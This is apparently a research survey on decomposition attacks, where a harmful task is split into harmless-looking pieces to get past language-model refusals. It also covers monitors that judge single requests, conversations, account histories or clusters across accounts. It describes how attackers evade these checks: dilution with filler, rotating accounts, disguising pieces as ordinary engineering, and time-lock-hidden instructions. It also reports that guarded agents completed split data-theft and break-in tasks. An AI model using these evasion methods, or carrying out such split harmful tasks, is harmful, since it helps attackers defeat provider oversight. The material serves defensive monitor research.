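DecompBench has 253 tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The agents work in a simulated company with a code repository, databases, file storage and a chat system. GPT-4o split each task into three to nine pieces, six on average. Kothamasu and colleagues sent the pieces one after another and cleared the agent's conversation history each time, so only the agent's earlier changes to the company's systems linked them.

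They tested seven agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The other six, leaving out Qwen3-Coder-30B, behaved much alike:

| Six agents with stronger safety training | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks refused | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Tasks fully completed | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |

A split task counted as refused if the agent declined any of its roughly six pieces, but the agents usually declined none. When a split-task attack failed, it was usually because the agent couldn't operate the software correctly. Refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of failures across the seven agents.

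Most of the pieces probably looked harmless. Three safety classifiers, reading each piece alone, labelled about 97% of them benign. The biology results give some reason to doubt the classifiers, but human labels on a sample of 150 pieces agreed with each classifier at least 94% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer of the split attacks than GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are smaller, older models from the same companies. After reading the agents' records, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking. That is not a reliable safeguard, because a developer who fixed the overthinking for honest customers would also make the attacks more successful. The team also ran the largest models only once.

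DecompBench shows that splitting a task defeats refusals, but it is less informative about misuse uplift because it doesn't show how much of the work the attacker needed a guarded model for. To check the tasks' difficulty, the team gave them whole to an 8-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed, and it completed none. They did not report giving it the pieces. A weak model might manage some of them, and an attacker in 2026 could choose a much stronger open-weight model.

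To study refusals of individual pieces, Liao and colleagues split 600 harmful goals into five questions each and put them to eight models, which answered about 90% of the questions with no sign of refusal. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% outright but partially refused another 19.2%, the highest rate of any model tested. It evidently detected some of the danger, yet language-model judges still found the results assembled from its answers competitive with those from the other models. DeepSeek's model refused 11.1% outright, and its assembled results tended to be less useful to an attacker. A safety test that scores one reply at a time can count a partial refusal as a success, even though the attacker keeps the part of the answer that the model gave.

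## Can a monitor that judges one request at a time catch a split task?

Brown and colleagues justify their defence by citing "the impossibility of misuse detection at the level of individual prompts". Their measurements don't show that such detection is impossible, since the classifier they trained still ranked a harmful piece above a benign one about three times in four. But there is an argument for the claim, which follows.

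1. A per-request monitor's verdict depends only on the request in front of it.
2. An attacker can split a harmful task so that every sub-request looks like benign traffic.
3. Blocking requests that look like this would block too many legitimate users.

If all of this is true, no threshold can flag the attacker's pieces without also flagging the honest requests that resemble them. Step 1 only restates the definition of a per-request monitor, so the argument depends on whether attackers can disguise every piece and on how many blocked honest users are too many.

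### The limit on a single verdict

Looking like benign traffic is a matter of degree, and statisticians have a measure for it. Let *P*<sub>0</sub> be the probability distribution of benign requests and *P*<sub>1</sub> the distribution of the attacker's sub-requests. Any set *A* of possible requests has some probability under each. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the two probabilities that any set can produce:

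TV(*P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>0</sub>) = sup<sub>*A*</sub> |*P*<sub>1</sub>(*A*) − *P*<sub>0</sub>(*A*)|.

The distance is 0 if the two kinds of request have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. If some type of question makes up 4% of attackers' requests and 3% of honest users' requests, and no other set of requests has a larger gap, the distance is 0.01.

This distance limits every possible per-request monitor:

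recall ≤ false-positive rate + TV(*P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>0</sub>).

To prove this, let *A* be the set of requests that the monitor flags. Its recall is *P*<sub>1</sub>(*A*) and its false-positive rate is *P*<sub>0</sub>(*A*), so the gap between them is at most the largest such gap over all sets of requests. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper about detecting failures in self-improving AI agents, uses the same bound and points out that the bound applies to everything the monitor receives, including any reference records.

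A larger or more capable monitor has the same limit, because an attacker's individual requests can be identical to an honest user's. This also applies to a probe that reads the model's internal activations. The model computes those activations from the request, so in a fresh session the same words produce the same activations, whoever sends them.

Suppose a monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the distance is 1%. Its recall is then at most 1.1% per request. An attacker who needs 20 sub-requests gives it 20 chances, and if the verdicts are independent, the chance of at least one flag is at most

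1 − (1 − 0.011)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 20%.

A benign user who also sends 20 requests has about a 2% chance of being flagged. The table extends these invented numbers to other request totals.

| Requests sent | Attacker flagged at least once (at most) | Benign user flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 19.8% | 2.0% |
| 200 | 89.1% | 18.1% |

An honest user who sends 200 requests is almost as likely to be flagged as an attacker who sends 20. A provider that treated a single flag as proof of misuse would therefore mostly punish its busiest customers.

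Independence here means that a flag on one of the attacker's pieces does not change the chance of a flag on the next. This is unlikely to be exactly true, because the pieces of one task often share a subject and a writing style. If the monitor always flagged either all 20 pieces or none, the attacker's chance of being flagged would stay at 1.1%. If it never flagged more than one piece per attack, the chance would be 22%. Assuming independence therefore gives an estimate near the top of the possible range.

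Even 22% overstates the protection, because the attacker can reword a blocked piece and continue. A per-request monitor can block a piece it flags, but it doesn't use that flag when it judges the next request. A monitor that did would be stateful.

### Why several requests hold more evidence than one

The simplest way to pool evidence is to count flags. With the same invented rates, suppose an attacker and a benign user each send 500 requests, and all of the attacker's requests are pieces of harmful tasks. The attacker would have about a 91% chance of collecting at least three flags, while the benign user would have about a 1.4% chance. A provider can thus turn a weak monitor into a fairly strong one by adding up its verdicts.

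Few tasks need 500 pieces, and sometimes even 500 would be too few for reliable detection. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies the same bound to software that looks for AI-written essays, and reports that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples when the distance is δ. For a distance of 1%, that is about 10,000 samples. The example above needs fewer because its flags pick out requests that are rare among honest users. If attackers sent only slightly more of some very common request than honest users do, the flags would accumulate much more slowly.

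Pooling also reveals combinations of requests, which matter more for split tasks. For example, many honest users might ask each of five questions, but hardly any would ask all five. The distance for each question could be zero while the distance for the whole set was close to 1. A monitor would then get no evidence from reading the questions separately, but nearly conclusive evidence from reading them together.

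### Which honest users count

The 1% distance in the example depends heavily on whether *P*<sub>0</sub> describes all the provider's benign traffic or only the requests of honest people working on the same subject as the attacker.

Suppose that one in 1,000 benign requests, and every piece of a split attack, concerns the biology of dangerous pathogens. A monitor that blocked the entire subject would have 100% recall and a false-positive rate of only 0.1%. The distance between the attacker's pieces and benign traffic as a whole would therefore be at least 99.9%, so splitting the task would hide almost nothing. But the monitor's false-positive rate on honest biologists' requests about these pathogens would be 100%.

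The argument for impossibility therefore needs the narrower comparison. It works only if the honest people who resemble the attacker matter too much for the provider to block them, and we can't determine that mathematically. The monitor above would block 10,000 of every 10 million benign requests. Society might accept this for a few subjects where one successful attack could kill a great many people, but it would be absurd for ordinary programming. Anthropic already accepts a milder version of this tradeoff when it blocks vulnerability searches in compiled programs.

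One good reply is that the burden falls on the people society most needs in that field, such as vaccine researchers. A provider can exempt people it has vetted, but the monitor then relies on who is asking as well as on the request.

The other reply is that attackers can move pieces of the task out of the blocked subject and into others, such as general laboratory technique or statistics. Each time the provider widens the block to follow them, it also blocks more honest users. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the end point as a system that allows only inputs and outputs from an approved list. The model would then work like a large lookup table. The provider could in principle check every combination of approved exchanges for safety, though there could be far too many.

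### Whether every piece can look benign

Real sub-requests often keep traces of the goal. The AUC figures from the biology experiment give a rough idea of how much. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022), which concerns a different detection problem, states the bound in a form that also keeps recall from exceeding 100%. The area under that limiting curve is the highest AUC that any monitor could achieve at distance *t*:

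AUC ≤ ½ + *t* − *t*²/2.

Brown and colleagues' trained classifier had an AUC of 0.76, which is possible only if the distance is at least 0.31. That is about 30 times the distance in the invented example, even though the benign requests in their test were also pieces of technical biology questions. Under the bound, a monitor could catch up to 31% of pieces at a distance of 0.31 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An attack split into six independent pieces could then have up to an 89% chance of being flagged at least once.

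These figures are upper bounds, and actual recall could be far lower. AUC averages over all thresholds, so the classifier's score might come largely from false-positive rates that no provider would tolerate. The result shows that the attacker's pieces in this experiment differed detectably from benign ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each answered fewer than half of the attacker's pieces.

An attacker could respond by splitting the task more finely. When Brown and colleagues plotted a model's internal representations of the requests, the requests looked more benign as the number of pieces increased. But each extra piece also gives the monitor another chance. Whatever the dependence between verdicts, the probability of at least one flag is at most the number of pieces multiplied by the sum of the false-positive rate and the distance. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this gives:

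| Pieces | Distance per piece | Highest possible chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 21% |
| 20 | 1% | 22% |
| 40 | 0.5% | 24% |

In this example, each doubling of the number of pieces halves the distance, so the attacker gains nothing. He lowers the ceiling only if the distance falls faster than the number of pieces rises. The plot does not show how fast the distance fell in the experiment, because it compresses the model's representations into two dimensions.

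#### Steps that stay suspicious

A monitor can stop a split task without detecting the whole task if it blocks one piece that the attacker needs. Some tasks probably contain such a piece. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* describes test questions that couldn't be split up well because each asked for a single fact that nobody could work out from other facts. The attacking model repeated the forbidden question as its "sub-question". Similarly, an AI agent that steals data has to take the data at some point, however innocent its preparations were.

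The usual reply is that the attacker can do the suspicious step himself or use a weaker model that has no safeguards. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* cites work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which a weak model used a guarded model for much of a malicious programming task, then made minor changes that turned the harmless result into a dangerous one.

Splitting a task gets around a per-request monitor only when the suspicious step is easy. Writing a ransom note is openly criminal but takes little skill, so a criminal can do it without the best model. A per-request monitor has its best chance when the suspicious step is also the hard one. For example, a request to make a pathogen more dangerous is suspicious because few honest people need to do that, and a weak model may be unable to help.

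#### The skill that splitting takes

Any text can be split into single letters, which nobody would block. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) use this extreme case to show the limits of their own attack. A user who knows which letters to request, and in what order, already has the text, so the model adds nothing. An attacker who uses larger pieces still has to know how they fit together and which requests will produce them. In the experiments in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, many attacks failed because the attacking model left out context that its sub-questions needed.

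Planning is getting easier, however. An attacker may be able to learn the structure of a task from the guarded model itself, and the 7-billion-parameter model in the biology experiment split questions well enough to gain a good deal. A better planner would produce better splits. But a planner that can divide a hard task finely may also be able to complete it, in which case the guarded model adds little, as happened with Qwen3-235B in the same experiment. The need for skill therefore protects best against attackers who have neither expertise nor a strong model of their own, and that group shrinks as open-weight models improve.

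### How safe answers add up

The total variation bound concerns what a monitor can detect. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* studies the same problem by measuring what the attacker learns.

Suppose there is a forbidden question with a correct answer. Let *p* be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before talking to the model, and *p*′ the probability he gives it afterwards. The leakage is

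*p*′ log(*p*′/*p*).

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's confidence has grown, and the factor *p*′ gives more weight to cases where he ends up nearly sure. With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a leakage of about 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but it gives a leakage of only about 0.02 because the attacker still doesn't believe the correct answer.

Now suppose a filter guarantees that no single exchange leaks more than ε on average, whatever the attacker asks and whichever of a given set of beliefs he starts with. The authors prove that over *k* exchanges the total leakage is at most

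*k*ε + *D*,

where *D* measures how much the answers depend on one another once the correct answer to the forbidden question is fixed. The theorem is about filters that can't see earlier exchanges, which is exactly the position of a per-request monitor.

If *D* is zero, the provider can still limit total leakage by being strict about each answer. To keep the total below 1 over 20 requests, it would have to allow no more than 0.05 per request. It would also have to guess how many requests the attacker will send.

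If *D* is large, judging single answers more strictly may not help at all. Suppose the secret is an hour on a clock face. One answer gives a random number of hours, and another gives the time that many hours after the secret. Either answer alone leaks nothing, but anyone with both can subtract the first from the second to find the secret. Real tasks seldom split so perfectly, but the example shows that a set of answers can be dangerous even if each answer is completely safe.

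#### What honest users would lose

To show how such a guarantee can make a model less useful, the paper describes a filter that returns the model's real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something harmless and useless. To meet the limit, *t* must be no more than ε divided by the leakage of the worst possible answer. If the worst answer leaks 1 and the limit is 0.05, the filter can return only 5% of real answers, so honest users would lose the other 95% wherever the provider applied it.

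A better filter might do less damage, but another theorem in the paper limits every filter that meets the guarantee. Roughly, an honest user can learn a lot only about matters that the forbidden knowledge does not determine. A cook would hardly notice the filter, but most of what a toxicologist wants to know might overlap with what a poisoner wants to know.

These theorems describe what a provider must give up to guarantee a limit on leakage. A monitor without this guarantee may still work, because *k*ε + *D* is an upper limit and a real attacker may learn much less. To apply the theorems, a provider would need a list of forbidden questions, their correct answers and a description of what attackers already believe. The measure also counts only information, and someone who is certain of the right answer may still be unable to carry out the work.

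The paper's experiments suggest that leakage of this kind occurs. They used 744 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that safety classifiers had flagged. Small attacking models had up to six exchanges with a larger model. On average, splitting the questions gave the attacking models more information than a standard jailbreak did, and it set off the classifiers less often. Experts had not considered the original questions explicitly dangerous, so the results are better evidence for the mechanism than for any estimate of real harm.

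### Theorems about filters in general

Other impossibility results for AI filters mostly concern whether a filter can work out what a text means or does, so they don't settle whether a monitor can catch a split task. The monitor may interpret each request correctly and still lack the evidence to catch the task.

Glukhov and colleagues (2023) begin with Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour belongs to a given category, unless the category includes all behaviours or none. A filter therefore can't sort every program correctly into harmful and harmless. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory and, as they acknowledge, does not technically apply to real ones. It also rules out only a perfect filter. A provider could block every program that its filter couldn't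 judge, but this would block some harmless programs too.

Their own theorem applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation a user requests to its output, such as encryption, and that the user may know how to reverse it when the filter does not. Any permitted output could then be a forbidden one in disguise. A filter would have to block everything to exclude every disguised output, and if it permits any output, it might as well permit them all.

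This theorem applies only to filters that see just the output, not to methods that read the model's internal representations. A monitor that also reads the user's request might notice the instruction to disguise the answer, and the authors say their strict result doesn't cover such monitors. They still expect monitors that combine inputs and outputs to be vulnerable to splitting. Their argument is an informal version of the one at the start of this section, and it also depends on the attacker's skill in splitting the task.

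#### Filters that are weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that have much less computing power than the models they protect. Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally do. These puzzles are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. An attacker can use one to hide a harmful instruction inside a prompt that looks ordinary. A model with enough time can unlock the instruction and follow it, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

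The theorem shows that at least one such model exists, and its proof uses a model that the authors designed to look for locked instructions and obey them. They admit that this behaviour may seem contrived, but argue that an outside body imposing filters needs them to work on any model, so a single counterexample is enough. This argument is reasonable for regulators who have no access to a model's internals, but weaker for a company that monitors its own model and can test how it behaves.

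Another theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. Its proof also uses a specially constructed definition of harm, under which whether an answer is harmful depends on something hidden inside it that no efficient filter can extract. The theorem proves that harm of this kind could exist, but not that bomb instructions or malware are examples of it.

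The version published in 2026, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, adds small experiments. Of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, one lightweight safety classifier failed to block 34% and another failed to block 79%. The paper presents this as support for its theory, but most of those prompts presumably contained no puzzle, so the result mainly shows that the classifiers were weak.

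Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presented the work as showing that filtered systems "can never be completely safe". That is a fair summary if it means that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but it doesn't follow that every filter on every model has a hole that attackers can find and use.

These theorems by Ball and colleagues each concern a single prompt or answer with something harmful hidden inside, not a split task. A provider could respond to the theorem about prompts by giving its filter as much computing power as the model. This would not help against a perfectly split task, because the individual pieces contain nothing hidden for a stronger filter to find.

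### When one request is enough

A per-request monitor can catch a split task if the attacker splits it badly, or if the task has a difficult step that few honest people would request. Blocking that step may be enough to stop the task, and in a narrow and very dangerous field, a provider can reasonably decide to block it even if that also blocks some honest specialists.

A monitor that judges one request at a time can't catch a split task whose difficult parts are all ordinary work. Much fraud and cybercrime seems to be like this. The dating-app company's instructions looked harmless, and so did nearly all the pieces in DecompBench. A better per-request monitor would still have to either block those requests for everyone or allow them for everyone. To treat the attacker differently from honest users, the provider has to use evidence from outside the request.

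## Monitors that remember a conversation or an account

Beyond the request itself, the easiest evidence to get is what the same person asked earlier. A stateful monitor usually uses a language model to judge these earlier requests, but the model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The monitor therefore has to leave something out, and the three main designs differ in what they omit.

| Design | What the judge reads | What the monitor forgets |
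|---|---|---|
| Sequential monitor | The whole conversation so far | Everything, when a new conversation starts |
| Rolling window | The account's latest requests, from any conversation | Anything older than the window |
| Suspicion buffer | The account's most suspicious requests, however old | Requests that looked harmless when they arrived |

### Rereading the whole conversation

After each new request, a sequential monitor rereads all the requests so far and evaluates whether together they serve a harmful goal. If its suspicion score crosses the threshold, the provider stops the conversation.

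Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues tested this design in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. Their dataset, DecomposedHarm, has 4,634 tasks for AI agents, image generation and question answering, each with a version split into harmless-looking steps. Without a monitor, the attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A small monitor with carefully written instructions had a defence success rate of 93%. It outperformed o3-mini, a stronger general model, and Llama Guard 4, a dedicated safety classifier, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by half. Chen and colleagues conclude that guarding against split tasks is "surprisingly easy".

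The monitor's 93% success rate means little without a false-positive rate. In DecomposedHarm, a label marks the sub-request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable, and the monitor gets credit for any flag at or before that point. A monitor that flagged every first message would therefore score 100%.

Pramod and colleagues reran several monitors on the agent tasks from the same dataset, allowing false positives on up to 10% of benign transcripts. A monitor that read one message at a time caught 78.4% of the harmful transcripts, and a sequential monitor caught 95.6%. Two monitors that used Chen and colleagues' instructions caught 94.4% and 94.9%. The high recall therefore held up when a second team tested it, although few providers could tolerate interrupting a tenth of their honest users.

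The test may understate how much memory helps a monitor. The model that wrote the agent's messages had seen the attacker's goal and sometimes acted on it earlier than the user's requests called for. The single-message monitor read these messages, which would have been more revealing than single messages in real traffic.

Synthetic conversations can also make a monitor that reads the whole transcript look better than it is. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) tested two safety classifiers on complete conversations. Both separated harmful from benign almost perfectly when the conversations were synthetic. On a set with attacks written by people, one still had an AUC of 0.997, but the other, a version of Llama Guard with 1 billion parameters, fell to 0.695. Mishra and colleagues also found that in one existing dataset every harmful conversation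 had three user messages and every benign one had only one, so a program that just counted messages would get a perfect score.

A sequential monitor tracks only one conversation. If someone opens a new session for each piece of a task, the monitor evaluates each piece separately, as a per-request monitor would, so the provider needs to keep a history for each account.

### A window over recent requests

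The simplest account-level memory is a rolling window, in which the provider keeps the account's last *k* requests from all its conversations. When a new request arrives, the oldest one drops out, and the judge reads what remains. Brown and colleagues tested this in their 2025 study of covert misuse, using split versions of their biology questions. They assumed *k* would be below 100 because the judge could read only so much text, and they treated 30 as realistic.

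The window worked well when about half of a user's requests were harmful. It failed against dilution, in which an attacker mixes the pieces of a task with unrelated harmless requests. The window treats all requests alike, so harmless ones push out harmful ones. If one request in 100 is harmful and these are evenly spaced, a window of 30 requests never contains two harmful ones.

A longer window would require the attacker to send more filler, but it would also take more compute to process, and a high enough proportion of filler would defeat a window of any fixed length.

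### A buffer of the most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues designed a buffer that decides what to keep by how suspicious a request is instead of how recent it is. It works in four steps:

1. A small classifier gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. If the score is among the account's highest so far, the request enters the buffer, displacing the lowest-scoring one if the buffer is full.
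3. A judge model reads the whole buffer, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or benign.
4. If the label is harmful, the system refuses the user's later requests.

Harmless filler with low scores never enters a full buffer, so a suspicious request from long ago can stay there alongside one from today. The judge can then detect a connection between them that the small classifier could not.

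To test the buffer, the team simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests and kept up to 30 requests from each. The table compares how well two judge models ranked harmful cases above benign ones when reading single requests and when reading a user's buffer.

| Judge model | AUC, single requests | AUC, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, trained on examples of the attack | 0.76 | 0.79 |
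| Llama-3-70B, a larger general model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model was worse than the small classifier at judging a single request but much better at judging thirty at once. Brown and colleagues attribute this to its greater ability to learn from the context it is given. The small classifier had learned to recognize suspicious requests, which helps little in deciding whether several requests belong together. A provider that added memory to its existing classifier without also moving to a more capable model might therefore gain very little.

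However, the first column ranks requests while the second ranks users, and a user with many harmful requests gives a judge many chances to notice one. Some simulated attackers also sent an unrealistic number of harmful requests. In a history of 400 requests, half of them harmful, the 200 harmful ones must have come from many different questions, because the attack split each question into at most about a dozen pieces. A real attacker with one project would leave less evidence.

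These results are much less encouraging than Chen and colleagues' finding that defence is easy, but differences between the tests could explain this. The sequential monitor received a whole task in one conversation, and its benign cases were ordinary multi-step tasks. Brown and colleagues scattered the harmful requests through long histories, and their benign users asked pieces of other technical biology questions. A judge also needs little expertise to see the purpose of a phishing campaign, but may need to understand the biology to recognise that five laboratory questions serve one dangerous purpose.

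### How dilution weakens the buffer

An invented example shows why the buffer resists dilution better than a window, and why false positives still increase. An attacker needs to send 10 harmful sub-requests, and hides each one among nine harmless requests in the first case and 99 in the second. The small classifier gives a high score to 60% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and the window and the buffer each hold 30 requests. The figures are averages and assume that when more requests score highly than the buffer can hold, each is equally likely to keep a place.

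| | 1 in 10 harmful | 1 in 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the attacker sends | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests in the window | 3 | 0.3 |
| High-scoring harmful requests in the buffer | 6 | 3.2 |
| High-scoring harmless requests in the buffer | 4.5 | 26.8 |
| High-scoring requests in an honest user's buffer after as many requests | 5 | 30 |

If an attacker dilutes harmful requests ten times as much, the window keeps a tenth of its evidence, while the buffer keeps about half. The attacker also has to pay for 900 more requests and wait for the answers.

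The last row shows the problem for honest users. After 100 requests, the attacker has about twice as many high-scoring requests as an honest user. If the provider flagged everyone with at least eight high-scoring requests, it would catch about 88% of attackers and wrongly flag about 13% of honest users. After 1,000 requests, both buffers are full of high-scoring requests, and the same rule would flag almost everyone.

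Dividing by the length of the history does not solve this. The attacker's share of high-scoring requests falls from 10.5% to about 5.6%, close to an honest user's 5%. The only useful evidence left is that about three of the 30 requests in the attacker's buffer belong to one project. The judge has to find that connection among 27 unrelated requests, which the classifier selected because they resemble misuse.

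Brown and colleagues found the same tendency, with dilution still raising false positives significantly for every classifier they tried. They also report precision, the share of flags that are correct, with thresholds set for 90% recall. When one request in 100 was harmful, 1.5% of the flags on single requests were correct, compared with 13% of the flags from the buffer. The buffer's precision stayed between 13% and 19% as the share of harmful requests fell from one in 10 to one in 4,000.

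The buffer's precision may have stayed stable because it flags users rather than single requests. Precision for single requests is bound to fall as harmful requests get rarer, but the mix of users in the test need not change. If the histories were no longer than 400 requests, then at one harmful request in 4,000, about nine in ten "harmful" users would have sent no harmful requests. No monitor could flag 90% of those users by detecting misuse, so the buffer's precision at that rate probably reflects the mix of users more than its ability to find attackers. Even at its best precision, four in five flags were wrong.

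### Recording what the user has obtained

Enough copies of one suspicious request can also fill a buffer and displace other parts of the task. Isak and Dressman tested a buffer that held the 20 messages most similar to known attack descriptions. Its recall fell from 59% to 43% when the history contained many copies of one session. Removing duplicates before they enter the buffer would reduce the problem.

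Their own design, Magnet, avoids it by keeping a checklist for each user. Experts first list the components of each attack they are worried about, such as a form that captures passwords. After each session, a language model reads the AI system's outputs and ticks off any components they contain. Magnet flags the user once the checklist covers a large enough part of some attack. Repeated components and unrelated sessions don't change the checklist. With heavy repetition, Magnet's recall stayed between 62% and 73%.

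Isak and Dressman compared three monitors on 336 simulated user histories:

| Monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Buffer of 20 messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

Most of the improvement came from having any memory across sessions. Magnet beat the buffer by only three percentage points, and adding harmless sessions barely worsened any monitor's performance.

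These precision figures are far higher than those of Brown and colleagues, but precision depends heavily on what share of the cases are harmful. If half of the 336 histories were harmful, both the buffer and Magnet wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a provider with a million honest users would wrongly flag about 40,000 of them.

Magnet also detects only attacks that experts have broken down into components. Because Magnet never removes items from its checklist, an honest web developer's list grows too. Over several years, she might build a login page, write code that sends email and draft a password-reset notice, all for different clients.

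### The costs of remembering

Rereading a conversation gets expensive as it grows. If a conversation has *N* messages of equal length, a monitor that reads each message once reads *N* messages in total, while one that rereads everything at every message reads

1 + 2 + … + *N* = *N*(*N* + 1)/2.

If a monitor rereads the whole conversation after each of 40 messages of 500 tokens, it processes 410,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 if it reads each message once. Pramod and colleagues note that the gap is usually smaller in practice, partly because a monitor need not give a judgement after every message. A provider can also use a small model for the rereading. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, sequential monitors using a model of only 2 billion parameters still had an AUC of at least 0.90 on split tasks.

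A buffer limits how much the monitor has to read, however long the history gets. It also changes less often than a rolling window, so the system can reuse more of its earlier computation. If high scores arrive at random times, a buffer of 30 changes about 107 times over 400 requests, whereas a rolling window changes with every request. An unchanged buffer needs no new verdict, so most requests from a long-standing user would wait only for the small classifier.

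Storage has limited older systems of this kind. *MalProtect* (2023) describes a defence for malware detectors that compares each new query with a sliding window of past ones, and notes that no query history can be infinite. Text takes up little space, though. Thirty requests of 1,000 tokens need roughly 120 kilobytes, so buffers of that size for 100 million accounts would need about 12 terabytes. Privacy is a more serious objection, because the provider would keep each user's most suspicious-looking requests for as long as the account exists.

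Those requests could be especially misleading about professionals. A virologist may send thousands of routine questions about grant applications, statistics and staff rotas, along with a few dozen about dangerous pathogens. The buffer throws away the routine questions, which are the best evidence that she has an ordinary job, and shows the judge only the alarming ones. A mistake would also harm her more than it would with a per-request monitor, because Brown and colleagues' design would refuse everything she asked afterwards instead of blocking one question.

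It is uncertain how often this would happen. The benign users in Brown and colleagues' test resembled specialists more than the general public, but they were simulated from exam-style questions. Measuring the error rate properly would require the histories of real virologists, security testers and toxicologists. A provider could let old entries expire, which would help an honest user who has finished work that looked suspicious, but also an attacker who is willing to wait. It could also have human reviewers read the full history of each flagged account, which is fairer but slower.

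Account-level monitors also assume that each account belongs to one person. A software company may send the requests of thousands of customers through one account. Their unrelated questions could together look like an attack, unless the company passes on an identifier for each customer. The assumption also fails when one person uses several accounts. In a 2026 study by Brown and colleagues, a monitor that caught essentially all split attacks within one context caught only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

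## Linking activity across accounts

An account-level monitor keeps a separate history for each account, so an attacker with several accounts can divide the evidence between them. Suppose a harmful task has 12 sub-requests, and a judge needs to read at least three of them together to recognise the goal. An attacker with six accounts can send two sub-requests from each, so no account's history contains the three that the judge needs. With 12 accounts, each history contains only one sub-request, and the monitor does no better than one that judges every request alone. Bans are also less effective, because closing one account leaves the others open and the attacker keeps the answers already collected.

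*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which proposed the suspicion buffer, acknowledges this weakness. It notes that an attacker who rotates accounts has to keep setting up new ones with different payment and verification methods. This requirement may limit how widely the attacker spreads a task, but the provider still needs evidence that the accounts are connected before it can reconstruct the task.

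### What can connect two accounts

| Evidence | What the provider might notice | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Several accounts share a card or a billing pattern | An employer may pay for many people, and criminals use stolen or disposable cards |
| Device | The same browser and hardware characteristics recur | People share computers, and some software disguises these characteristics |
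| Network | Logins come from the same internet addresses | A university or privacy service can put thousands of strangers behind one address |
| Timing | New accounts become busy just after a ban | A product launch also brings many new users at once |
| Content | Requests share wording or a subject | Honest people often work on the same problem |

In a February 2026 case, Anthropic combined several of these signals, including internet addresses, payment patterns and other metadata, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges*.

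Payment and network evidence often identifies the people who supplied the accounts rather than the people who used them. Someone used one account in Anthropic's September report to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account's operator was a reseller who logged in through the same proxies (relay computers that hide a user's location) as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. The reseller had more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A monitor that pooled these messages would have mixed one virologist's work with other customers' requests. Anthropic could ban the account without separating the customers, but a provider looking for a task split across accounts also has to compare the content of the requests.

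### An attack spread over many conversations

Brown and colleagues built a distributed attack to test whether a monitor could make that comparison. A coordinating model is given the whole task and passes pieces of it to agents in separate conversations, none of which contains the goal. The provider sees only the agents' conversations, because the attacker can run the coordinator on his own computers.

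The test tasks came from Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which the solver must extract hidden text from a practice system. On ten hard puzzles, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none by itself. It solved 36.7% when it coordinated GPT-5.2 agents and disguised their work as ordinary engineering, and 40.0% when it coordinated them without the disguise. The disguise therefore seems to have lowered the success rate only slightly, although ten puzzles are too few to measure the difference precisely. Spreading the work over more agents lowered the success rate to 20%.

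The attacker gained nothing from the guarded model when the coordinator was stronger. GLM-5, another open-weight model, solved 90% of the puzzles both with and without disguised help. The distributed attack is most useful to someone whose own model can plan a task but can't carry it out.

A standard monitor that reads one conversation at a time caught only about 20% of these distributed attacks. On average, it caught attacks split within a single conversation while the attacker was still gaining access, but distributed attacks could complete almost the whole break-in before it caught them.

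### Clustering requests by what they contain

The cross-account monitor that Brown and colleagues designed in response ignores payments, devices and networks. It groups requests by their content, whichever account they come from, in five steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the new request along with its conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
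3. The system compares the vector with the centre of each existing cluster of requests. The request joins the closest cluster if the match is good enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
4. The cluster stores the request and its score, discards duplicates, and ranks its contents from most to least suspicious.
5. If the request is suspicious enough by itself, or the cluster has accumulated enough evidence from different sessions, a language-model judge reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier ones. It then allows or refuses the new request. If neither condition holds, the request goes through without reaching the judge.

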